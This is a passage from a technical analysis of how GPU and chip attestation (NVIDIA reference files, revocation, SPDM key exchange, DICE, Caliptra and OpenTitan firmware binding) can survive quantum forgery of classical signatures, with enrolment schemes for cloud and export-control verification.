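An attacker who could forge these files wouldn't need to falsify the measurements, because the GPU could correctly report the hash of malicious firmware and a forged reference file would list that hash as genuine. This is especially dangerous if the enrolled key belongs to an early boot stage, because the comparison with reference values may then be the only step that detects changes to later firmware.

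NVIDIA therefore needs to sign its reference files with a post-quantum scheme before the forgery date. It could switch when it replaces the certificates for the two reference files, which it presumably has to do soon because the ones in Intel's sample expire in October and December 2027.

If NVIDIA has stopped issuing reference files for older firmware, somebody can instead record a hash of each old file in a post-quantum log now. Verifiers can later accept the file because its log entry dates from before signatures could be forged. The log helps only if verifiers refuse files that aren't in it. OpenSSF makes this point about Sigstore, where a post-quantum log of classical certificates would detect a forgery but not prevent it.

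The network hardware that connects the GPUs needs the same work. NVIDIA's *COSE Validation* describes a separate three-certificate chain for that hardware's reference files, with a root, a certificate for the product line and one for the signer. According to NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*, the company both vouches for the devices and publishes their correct measurements. Having NVIDIA do both simplifies migration, but customers have no second source if a reference file is wrong.

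### Revocation and the verifier's own software

When a verifier asks NVIDIA whether a certificate is still good, NVIDIA's signed answer repeats a random number from the request so that an old answer can't be reused. An attacker who can forge the signature can write a new answer with the right number and report a revoked certificate as good. The attacker could also report good certificates as revoked and shut down a competitor's fleet.

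An attacker on the network may only need to block the answer to a revocation lookup, not forge it. Chrome Root Program lists blocked lookups and timeouts among the ongoing problems of online revocation. By default, Chrome instead relies on a list of important revocations that Google sends to browsers. A chip registry could similarly publish its current list of revoked keys under a post-quantum tree head. Each verifier would then need a limit on how old its copy may be, perhaps a day for a bank and an hour for a more sensitive use.

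NVIDIA might reasonably revoke all the old certificates after the forgery date, because nobody should use them for new attestations. Verifiers should check the reason and the date of a revocation, since treating every revocation as a failure would make every enrolled chip fail. If NVIDIA revoked GPU B's old certificate in 2034 as part of a general retirement, the 2028 enrolment is unaffected, but if it did so because the key leaked in 2027, the enrolment may be false.

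The verifier's software needs post-quantum protection too. It contains the trusted root certificates, the log's public keys and the cut-off date, so an attacker who could forge a software update could change all of them. Moving the cut-off to 2034 would let in years of forged enrolments.

Many customers send the GPU's report to a service instead of running a verifier themselves, and get back a signed token with the result. An attacker who can forge that token bypasses all seven steps, so the services also have to sign their tokens with a post-quantum scheme. In Intel's combined check, NVIDIA signs a token about the GPU and Intel copies its contents into a token of its own, so both tokens need post-quantum signatures. Intel also offers a verifier that customers can run locally, but it still depends on NVIDIA for reference files and revocation answers.

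Intel's combined check also covers the processor beside the GPU, and that processor needs its own enrolment or replacement. One request can include up to eight GPUs and returns a single overall result, so one unenrolled GPU could make a whole server fail the check. During the transition, owners will want to read the individual results.

### The key exchange

The bank also needs a private connection to the GPU, because its data passes through memory that the cloud company can read. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, explain that the driver and the GPU agree on a secret key by Diffie-Hellman exchange before attestation begins. In the elliptic-curve version, the driver picks a secret number $a$ and sends $aG$, and the GPU picks $b$ and sends $bG$. Both sides can then compute the same point:

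$$a(bG) = b(aG) = abG.$$

Someone who sees only $aG$ and $bG$ can't normally find $abG$. With Shor's algorithm, however, an attacker can recover $a$ from $aG$ and multiply it by $bG$ to get $abG$. On the H100, this one secret leads to all 44 session keys that Gu and colleagues list.

This threat applies to data customers send today. A cloud company could record the key exchange and the encrypted traffic in 2027, then decrypt the traffic once it had a quantum computer. It would have to break each session separately, so it would probably choose the valuable ones. Enrolment doesn't protect these recordings, because the weakness is in the key exchange, not the chip's identity.

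After the forgery date, an attacker in control of the server could also interfere with a live session:

1. The attacker calculates the GPU's old attestation key in advance.
2. When the bank's driver starts a session, the attacker's device answers in the GPU's place and signs the exchange with the old key.
3. The bank's verifier sends its challenge. The attacker passes it to the real GPU B, which returns a genuine report signed with the new key.
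4. All seven steps pass, and the bank sends its data to the attacker's device.

To stop an impostor, the new key has to sign the key exchange, or the report has to include a hash of the exchange. The verifier can then tell that the enrolled chip is at the other end of the connection. The exchange also needs a post-quantum method such as ML-KEM, because a new signature alone would leave recorded traffic readable.

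NVIDIA's driver had neither protection in 2024. The source code in NVIDIA's *SPDM Object Module* from that year allows only one configuration, which uses P-384 for both the signature and the key exchange. The driver doesn't check the GPU's certificates at this point either, because NVIDIA leaves that to the verifier. This is reasonable, but it means that a post-quantum verifier has to check which key signed the session as well as which key signed the report. The bulk encryption uses AES with a 256-bit key and can stay as it is.

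Network devices may take longer. NVIDIA's use P-384 signatures for attestation over SPDM 1.1 (NVIDIA, 2025). The company's later documentation adds the newer ConnectX-9 network card and NVLink 6 switch but still specifies SPDM 1.1, which has no post-quantum signatures. A customer whose work spans many servers would therefore have enrolled GPUs connected by hardware whose identities could be forged. Encrypting the data between servers in software would reduce the risk, provided the software used a post-quantum key exchange.

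### What a successful check doesn't show

The routine proves that the chip answering today is the one that enrolled in 2028, but not where that chip is. NVIDIA's results for a GPU include its model, identifier, driver version and debugging status, but not its location. If the owner had moved GPU B from Virginia to another country in 2031, it would still pass.

To check a chip's location, a verifier needs a separate test, such as the timing scheme described earlier, and the chip has to sign its timed replies with the new key.

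An owner can also use a genuine chip for work they promised not to do. An export-control agency or treaty inspector may want to know which AI model the GPU is training, but the measurements identify only firmware and settings, and the same approved firmware can run both permitted and forbidden jobs.

The "driver" measurements in an NVIDIA GPU's attestation result come from the GPU and don't cover the host computer's copy of the driver. In the NVIDIA forum post *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a developer who had assumed they did describes modifying the driver module on the host and loading it. The check against the reference values still passed. A customer who wants evidence about the host software has to get it from the processor's attestation.

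Measurements also don't reflect anything that changes after the chip makes them, so if an attacker exploits a bug after genuine firmware has started, the start-up measurements stay the same. D'Onghia and Lioy describe Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture, which can keep measuring files while the machine runs. They also favour fast signature schemes for attestation, because quicker checks leave an attacker less time to go unnoticed. More frequent checks help only if the measurements cover what the attacker changed.

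The bank can accept most of these limits because it controls its own workload and mainly wants to keep the cloud company out. An export-control agency that gets the same successful result knows that GPU B still exists and that somebody can reach it over a network.

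## What forged firmware and later updates do to an enrolled key

If an attacker uses a quantum computer to compute the private key that a chip maker uses to sign firmware, a boot ROM that checks only RSA or ECDSA signatures will start any code the attacker signs. Loading that code onto the chip is easy for whoever controls the server, such as a cloud company that wants to read a customer's data or an owner who wants to hide what an exported GPU is doing.

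Forged firmware can still run on a chip after enrolment, and it can sign reports as that chip unless the chip lets only the genuine firmware use the new key.

### Forged firmware against each binding

The outcome depends on what a piece of firmware has to match before the chip gives it the key:

| How the chip protects the new key | What firmware has to match | Can forged firmware get the key? |
|---|---|---|
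| Ordinary storage | Nothing | Yes, by reading it |
| Signer binding | The maker's public signing key | Yes, because the forged signature verifies under that key |
| Version binding | A version number in the signed header | Yes, because the forger chooses the number |
| Exact-code binding | The hash of the genuine firmware | No |

Binding a key to the firmware's signer or version fails because the inputs come from data that only the classical signature protects. In OpenTitan's *Identities and Root Keys*, for example, the keys that survive updates depend on a tag in the firmware's signed manifest, a header that lists the firmware's properties. A forger can copy the genuine tag into a forged manifest. OpenTitan also limits which key versions a boot stage can obtain, but the previous stage reads that limit from the manifest too, so the forger can set it as high as needed.

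If the chip generated its key at random and stored it encrypted, the same table applies to the wrapping key.

Forged firmware that obtains the enrolled key can pass all seven steps of the verifier's routine, because the enrolment record is genuine, the date is early enough, and the report can contain the published hashes of firmware that isn't running. The forged firmware could also send the seed to the attacker, who could then impersonate the chip from a laptop long after the chip has been recycled.

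With exact-code binding, the secret depends on the firmware's hash rather than its signature, so forging a signature doesn't help an attacker. The attacker would need malicious firmware with the same hash as the genuine firmware, and for SHA-384, finding it would take about $2^{192}$ quantum steps.

### The conditions for exact-code binding

This protection holds only if six conditions are true:

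1. The boot ROM measures the firmware before it releases any secret, and the firmware can't supply its own hash.
2. Nobody can replace the measuring code by forging a classical signature.
3. The device secret stays locked until the next reset.
4. The genuine firmware has no flaw that leaks its secret or makes it sign false statements.
5. No copy of the key or the device secret exists elsewhere.
6. The measurements include security settings as well as code.

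OpenTitan's hardware reads the firmware's hash from a register that software fills in during start-up. The hash of genuine firmware is public, so if forged firmware could write to that register, it could enter the genuine hash and receive the genuine secret. OpenTitan therefore requires registers that earlier code can lock.

Owners could easily overlook the condition about the measuring code, DICE. Trusted Computing Group's *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* (2024) allows makers to build a DICE that they can update after sale. DICE doesn't measure itself, so updating it normally leaves the firmware's secret unchanged, and customers have to trust the maker's update process. If that process relies on RSA or ECDSA, a forger could replace DICE, read the device secret and compute the chip's keys for every past and future firmware version. The measurements would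 look normal. Owners should ask whether the code that reads the device secret is fixed in the silicon and, if not, which signature algorithm protects it.

A designer can lock the device secret with memory that works only once per start, or with hardware that allows reads only while the ROM's instructions are running. The specification also says that an attempt to read the device secret while a debug port is open must fail or return an unrelated value.

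Google forbids an earlier boot stage from offering later stages any service that uses the earlier stage's secret. Such a service might sign whatever forged firmware submitted, even if the firmware couldn't read the enrolled key.

A flaw in genuine firmware can do as much damage as a forged signature. Trusted Computing Group's *Extended VRT0010-11 Guidance* (2026) describes a bug in the TPM reference code that could let an attacker load only the public half of an outside key and have the TPM certify that it was protecting the private half. An enroller who accepted that certificate would have enrolled a key whose private half might be stored outside the TPM, such as on a laptop.

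Fixing a leak doesn't make the old key safe again. The corrected release gets a new secret, but anyone who copied the old secret still has it, and the chip recomputes it whenever somebody boots the old release. Makers usually block old releases with a counter stored in the chip's fuses. Caliptra's boot ROM, for example, rejects firmware whose version number is below the counter's value.

A forger can bypass that counter by putting the old code under a new manifest with a higher number. The code still has the same hash, so it gets the same secret unless the chip also measures the version number. According to CHIPS Alliance, Caliptra derives the secret for its runtime firmware using a measurement of the manifest, which should stop this attack at that level. Whatever the chip does, the registry should revoke the enrolled key of any release with a known leak.

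Copying of the device secret is mainly a risk at the factory. The Trusted Computing Group notes that the maker or the owner may know the secret, depending on how the maker installed it. Anyone who stole a list of these secrets could calculate the enrolled key of every chip on the list without touching the chips. Google requires the system that generates the secrets not to keep them. Firmware can create the same problem on a smaller scale if it saves the finished ML-DSA key in flash to speed up the next start.

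Settings can change what firmware does without changing its hash, so a chip should mix them into the secret or include them in every report. The Linux kernel documentation describes an interface on recent NVIDIA GPUs for changing settings, including the confidential-computing mode, without a firmware update.

### What forged firmware can still do

Forged firmware will still start on a chip that meets all these conditions, and it can shut the chip down. If the firmware can also burn the fuses used to derive keys, it can permanently destroy the enrolled key, and the chip will need an inspection to get another.

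Forged firmware can also expose data, even if a customer sends it only after a successful check, because the firmware can change afterwards. Caliptra can replace its runtime firmware while the machine keeps running, which CHIPS Alliance calls a hitless update. A cloud company that could forge signatures might pass the check, then load forged firmware while the customer's data is still in the processor's memory.

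Caliptra would reveal this because, besides measuring the current firmware, it keeps a running hash of every version since the power came on. CHIPS Alliance explains that a bad version can't remove itself from this hash, so if somebody reloads genuine firmware, the next report shows that the bad version ran. This alerts the customer to the exposure but doesn't undo it, and turning the power off clears the record.

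An owner who wants to use a chip secretly can therefore start forged firmware, do the forbidden work, switch the power off and return to genuine firmware before the next check. The best defence is to send challenges at random times. If a verifier sends $\lambda$ challenges an hour on average and forged firmware runs for $T$ hours, the chance that no challenge arrives during that time is

$$e^{-\lambda T}.$$

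With one challenge a day, six hours of secret use of forged firmware has a 78% chance of going unchallenged. With one an hour, the chance falls to about 0.25%. The deadline for answering has to be shorter than the time a restart takes, because otherwise the owner could wait for a challenge and then switch back to genuine firmware before answering.

When a chip misses the deadline, the verifier can't tell whether it is running forged firmware or has failed, lost its network connection or received a legitimate update. If 1% of a fleet of 100,000 chips is offline on an ordinary day, another 20 running forged firmware wouldn't stand out among the 1,000 that are already silent. An inspector would have to look for chips that go silent unusually often, or at times when the data centre's power use suggests they are busy.

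### When someone forges a later stage

Suppose GPU B, the chip that enrolled in February 2028, keeps its enrolled key in its first updatable stage. In 2035 the cloud company leaves that stage alone but installs a forged version of the next one. The GPU then starts as follows:

1. The boot ROM hashes the first stage, finds the same value as in 2028 and gives the stage the same secret. The first stage regenerates the enrolled key.
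2. The first stage checks the signature on the forged firmware. If this check uses RSA or ECDSA, the forgery passes.
3. The first stage hashes the forged firmware and derives a key for it. It certifies this key with the enrolled key and puts the hash in the certificate.
4. The first stage erases the enrolled key and starts the forged firmware.

The forged firmware now has a working key and a genuine certificate, but the certificate contains the forged firmware's hash. The bank's verifier rejects the report because that hash isn't among the reference values. The forged firmware could send an old certificate that names the genuine firmware, but it can't answer a fresh challenge without the matching private key.

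The Android Open Source Project's *Device Identifier Composition Engine* also explains that each stage certifies the next so that no stage can escape measurement by forging its own certificate. The erasure in step 4 is just as important. *The Lazarus Effect* (2020), a paper on recovering compromised small devices, also has the early code erase the device key before any untrusted software starts.

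The certificate must include the hash, not just a version number. Some TPMs have firmware-limited keys, which work much like the keys in this example. When the firmware changes, the TPM switches to a new key and its bootloader certifies that key. Trusted Computing Group's *EK-Based Key Attestation with TPM Firmware Version* (2025) treats the version field in the certificate as a clear sign of which firmware is running. After the forgery date, the field would no longer be a clear sign, because a forger could give malicious firmware the version number of a genuine release.

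### When someone forges the first stage

If the cloud company forges the first stage instead, the boot ROM calculates a different secret, so GPU B can't regenerate its enrolled key. The forged stage controls everything that starts after it, so it can skip measurements or certify false ones. But all its certificates lead back to a key that isn't in the enrolment record.

The attacker could compute GPU B's old private key and use it to certify the unrecorded key. Verifiers that follow the rules from earlier sections will reject this certificate, because those rules don't let an old key add a new one after the closing date or to a chip that has already enrolled. A verifier that made an exception for "updated" chips would accept the forged stage, because a legitimate update to the first stage also produces an unrecorded key.

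The enroller also has to choose the right key. In OpenTitan, the chip derives its creator identity key from the device secret, the ROM and the fuse settings, but not from the first updatable stage, ROM_EXT. The chip has to clear this key before ROM_EXT hands control to the owner's firmware, which suggests that ROM_EXT can use it. If so, a forged ROM_EXT could use the key to certify false measurements. The next key in the chain depends on ROM_EXT's hash, so it would be safer to enrol.

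Google's profile avoids the problem by having DICE destroy the higher private key before any measured firmware starts.

### Why an update breaks the chain

The protection against a forged first stage also affects legitimate updates. Suppose that in 2033 the maker finds a bug in GPU B's first stage, $F$, and releases a corrected version, $F'$. The new version gets a different key, which isn't in the enrolment record. The old version can't calculate that key in advance because it has no access to the device secret, and the new version can't calculate the old key either. CHIPS Alliance notes the same limit in Caliptra, where one firmware image can't calculate another image's keys in advance.

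$F$ cannot safely use the enrolled key to sign a new public key made by $F'$. The device would have to start $F'$, copy out the public key and restart with $F$ before signing. The public key has to pass through the server on the way, and $F$ cannot distinguish a key made by $F'$ from one made on a laptop. The two versions share no secret that forged firmware lacks, so forged firmware could send $F$ any message that $F'$ could send.

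The exchange works well in a trusted setting. The Trusted Computing Group suggests something similar for TPMs with a timing flaw in their RSA decryption, where the owner uses the RSA key once to vouch for an elliptic-curve key. The owner can take a "leap of faith" that no attacker is interfering at that moment, or an IT department can do the exchange in a trusted environment while it installs the corrected firmware. The group says the change to post-quantum keys will be similar.

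If the bug in $F$ leaked its secret, however, a signature by the enrolled key proves nothing, even in a trusted setting. The old key may therefore be useless for security fixes, which are the updates that matter most.

### Preparing for a successor

Owners can prepare for such updates in four ways:

| Arrangement | Work before the closing date | Work when the first stage needs an update |
|---|---|---|
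| Freeze a small first stage | Write and review the code | None planned |
| Enrol keys for prepared images | Start every image on every chip | Switch to a prepared image |
| Commit to hashes of the next keys | Start every image, then record only hashes | Switch, then reveal the key |
| Inspect the chip again | None | Visit every server |

**Freezing the first stage** is the simplest option. Google calls firmware that never changes a ROM extension, because any modification would change its secret and invalidate the chip's certificates. If this firmware runs first, Google considers it as secure as a full hardware implementation of its profile. The frozen stage needs only enough code to hash the next stage, check a post-quantum signature on it, certify its key and erase its own secrets.

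Caliptra already separates the code in this way. Its boot ROM rejects a hitless update that would change the hash of the first stage, so makers have a reason to put functions that change often in the runtime firmware. The Trusted Computing Group lets the maker decide how often the first stage should change.

The risk is a bug in the frozen code. If the chance that somebody finds a bug serious enough to force a change is $q$ each year, the stage lasts $y$ years with probability $(1-q)^y$. It has an 82% chance of lasting ten years if $q$ is 2%, and a 60% chance if $q$ is 5%. These rates are guesses, but the code should be as small as possible because smaller code is likely to have fewer bugs. The maker can fix some bugs without changing the frozen stage by adding a small corrective stage after it, which the frozen stage measures and certifies like any other firmware. This can't repair a flaw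 that leaks the enrolled key.

**Enrolling prepared images** gives the chip a spare first stage. Before the closing date, the maker releases several versions of it. Each chip starts every version, generates and enrols a key under it, and then returns to the version it will use every day. If that version turns out to have a bug, the owner switches to a spare whose key is already in the record. The maker mustn't advance the anti-rollback counter during enrolment, or the chip might be unable to return to its daily version.

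Although a prepared image can't contain a fix for an undiscovered bug, it can avoid having the same bug, especially if a different team writes it with a different cryptographic library. One spare image could omit every optional feature, and another could use SLH-DSA for all its signatures.

Each spare is also another piece of genuine firmware that an attacker can boot and search for flaws. Verifiers should therefore reject spare keys until the registry activates them in an entry with a post-quantum signature.

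**Committing to hashes** comes from KERI (Key Event Receipt Infrastructure), a system for managing digital identities that Hardman describes in a white paper. KERI users publish a hash of their next public key long before they need that key. If a quantum computer breaks the current key, the user reveals the next one and signs the change with it. Anyone can hash the revealed key and compare the result with the published hash. The attacker can't make the change because the next public key was secret until then. When making the change, the user also publishes a hash of the key that will come after it.

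For chips, the owner would record hashes of the spare keys instead of the keys themselves. Four SHA-384 hashes take 192 bytes, while four ML-DSA-87 public keys take about 10 KB. Hiding the keys would also prevent someone who found a slow attack on ML-DSA in, say, 2032 from starting on a spare before the chip revealed it. A revealed spare would be as exposed as any other key, so a hidden ML-DSA key can't replace an SLH-DSA reserve.

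KERI doesn't solve the problem of future firmware. A person can generate the next key at any time, but a chip with exact-code binding can generate it only by running the firmware that will use it, so the owner still has to prepare firmware images in advance. The chip's chain of successors ends with the last prepared image, while KERI's can continue indefinitely.

**Inspecting the chip again** works for any update. As with a disputed enrolment, the inspector has the disconnected chip sign fresh challenges, first under the old firmware and then under the new, and records the new key. The enrolled key identifies the chip, so the inspector can usually skip the hardware tests that an unenrolled chip would need, but not if the old secret has leaked.

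The inspector has to make sure no forged firmware runs during the visit. This requires either an emergency start-up mode, like the one in Ahola and colleagues' repair scheme, or direct control over the memory that the boot ROM reads.

If a visit takes 20 minutes and each server has eight GPUs, inspecting 100,000 GPUs takes about 4,200 hours, or two years' work for one person. This is practical once or twice in a fleet's life but not every month.

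A frozen first stage with one or two enrolled spare keys looks like the best choice for chips that must identify themselves well into the 2030s. Hashing the spare keys adds almost no work. For chips that will retire within a few years, a frozen first stage is probably enough, and the owner can inspect or replace the chips if it fails.

### When the boot ROM checks hash-based signatures

Most of these difficulties disappear if the boot ROM requires an LMS or SPHINCS+ signature on firmware, as Caliptra 1.x and OpenTitan can. An attacker who has broken the maker's ECDSA key then still can't start forged firmware. Infineon's SLB 9672 gets similar protection from XMSS.

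Signer binding then becomes reasonable. The chip will only start a first stage that carries the maker's hash-based signature, so a key available to all of the maker's releases can survive updates without prepared images or inspections. The first stage can also check later firmware with ML-DSA, and an attacker can't remove that check without a new hash-based signature.

The ROM has to *require* the hash-based signature, as Caliptra's does once the LMS fuse is burnt. If it accepted either a hash-based or an ECDSA signature, a forger would use ECDSA. Caliptra's LMS uses 192-bit hashes to keep signatures small, so Grover's algorithm would need about $2^{96}$ steps to find an input that matches a given hash. That is a smaller margin than elsewhere in the design but still far beyond what is feasible.

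A thief who steals the maker's hash-based signing key could start malicious firmware on any of its chips. The maker could also enable forgery by accidentally using one of its one-time keys twice. Caliptra lets the owner require a second signature with the owner's own keys, so a thief would have to steal keys from both the maker and the owner. Exact-code binding is another defence, because the thief's firmware would still have a different hash even if it were signed with the stolen key. This binding is probably worth the trouble for export control, where the maker's signing key would be a valuable target for a foreign government.

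### Adding post-quantum checks above a classical ROM

Some companies suggest that software alone can bring post-quantum secure boot to existing devices. In *PQC secure boot in under 5 KB RAM*, PQShield, which sells cryptographic software, advertises a library for checking post-quantum signatures. The company writes that because customers deploy it as software, there is "little need to change silicon" and the library can protect devices in the field for years.

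Memory is then no longer a major obstacle. But if the boot ROM checks only a classical signature, an attacker can forge the first piece of firmware and leave out any checks the maker added.

*Hybrid Secure Boot with Post-Quantum Verification on ESP32-Class Targets*, from the chip maker Espressif, describes a prototype that adds ML-DSA-65 to the start-up of the ESP32-C5, a small microcontroller for connected devices. The ROM still checks the bootloader with a classical signature. The bootloader then checks the application, first with ML-DSA and then with ECDSA, and stops if either check fails. The ML-DSA check takes about 68 milliseconds and the ECDSA check about 7.

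The device compares the ML-DSA public key with a trusted copy inside the bootloader. A forger who can sign bootloaders can replace that copy or remove the check altogether, and the ROM will start the altered bootloader. Espressif calls the design a research prototype and says that the ROM check remains classical. But it goes too far in suggesting that the ML-DSA signature deals with attackers who collect signed firmware now and break the keys later. The application's signature resists such attackers, but the bootloader's doesn't. Ahola and colleagues similarly warn that simply using post-quantum protocols alongside older ones isn't secure.

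The extra check still helps against an attacker who can replace the application but not the bootloader. For example, a device might accept application updates over the network while its hardware blocks changes to the memory that holds the bootloader. This protection is less reassuring in a data centre, where the suspect may own the hardware.

The check is much more useful when the chip also has an enrolled key with exact-code binding. Suppose the frozen first stage contains both the post-quantum check and the maker's post-quantum public key. The update still can't prevent a forger from replacing that stage and starting forged firmware, but the chip then loses its enrolled key, so a verifier can detect the forgery. A report that leads back to the enrolled key lets the verifier conclude that the genuine first stage ran and confirmed that the next piece of firmware had a valid post-quantum signature.

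The owner has to install the check before enrolling the chip, because adding it later would change the key. The first stage should also contain a second key from the maker, using a different signature family such as SLH-DSA, in case ML-DSA fails.

Espressif's prototype doesn't include an enrolled key, but NVIDIA may be able to combine one with a post-quantum firmware check on its Hopper GPUs. The GPUs' main firmware, GSP-RM, starts only after a smaller stage called FMC has checked it, and NVIDIA could add ML-DSA to that check in an update. An attacker who can forge RSA-3072 signatures could replace FMC and remove the check. Whether a customer could detect the replacement depends on whether NVIDIA includes FMC's hash when it derives the key to be enrolled.
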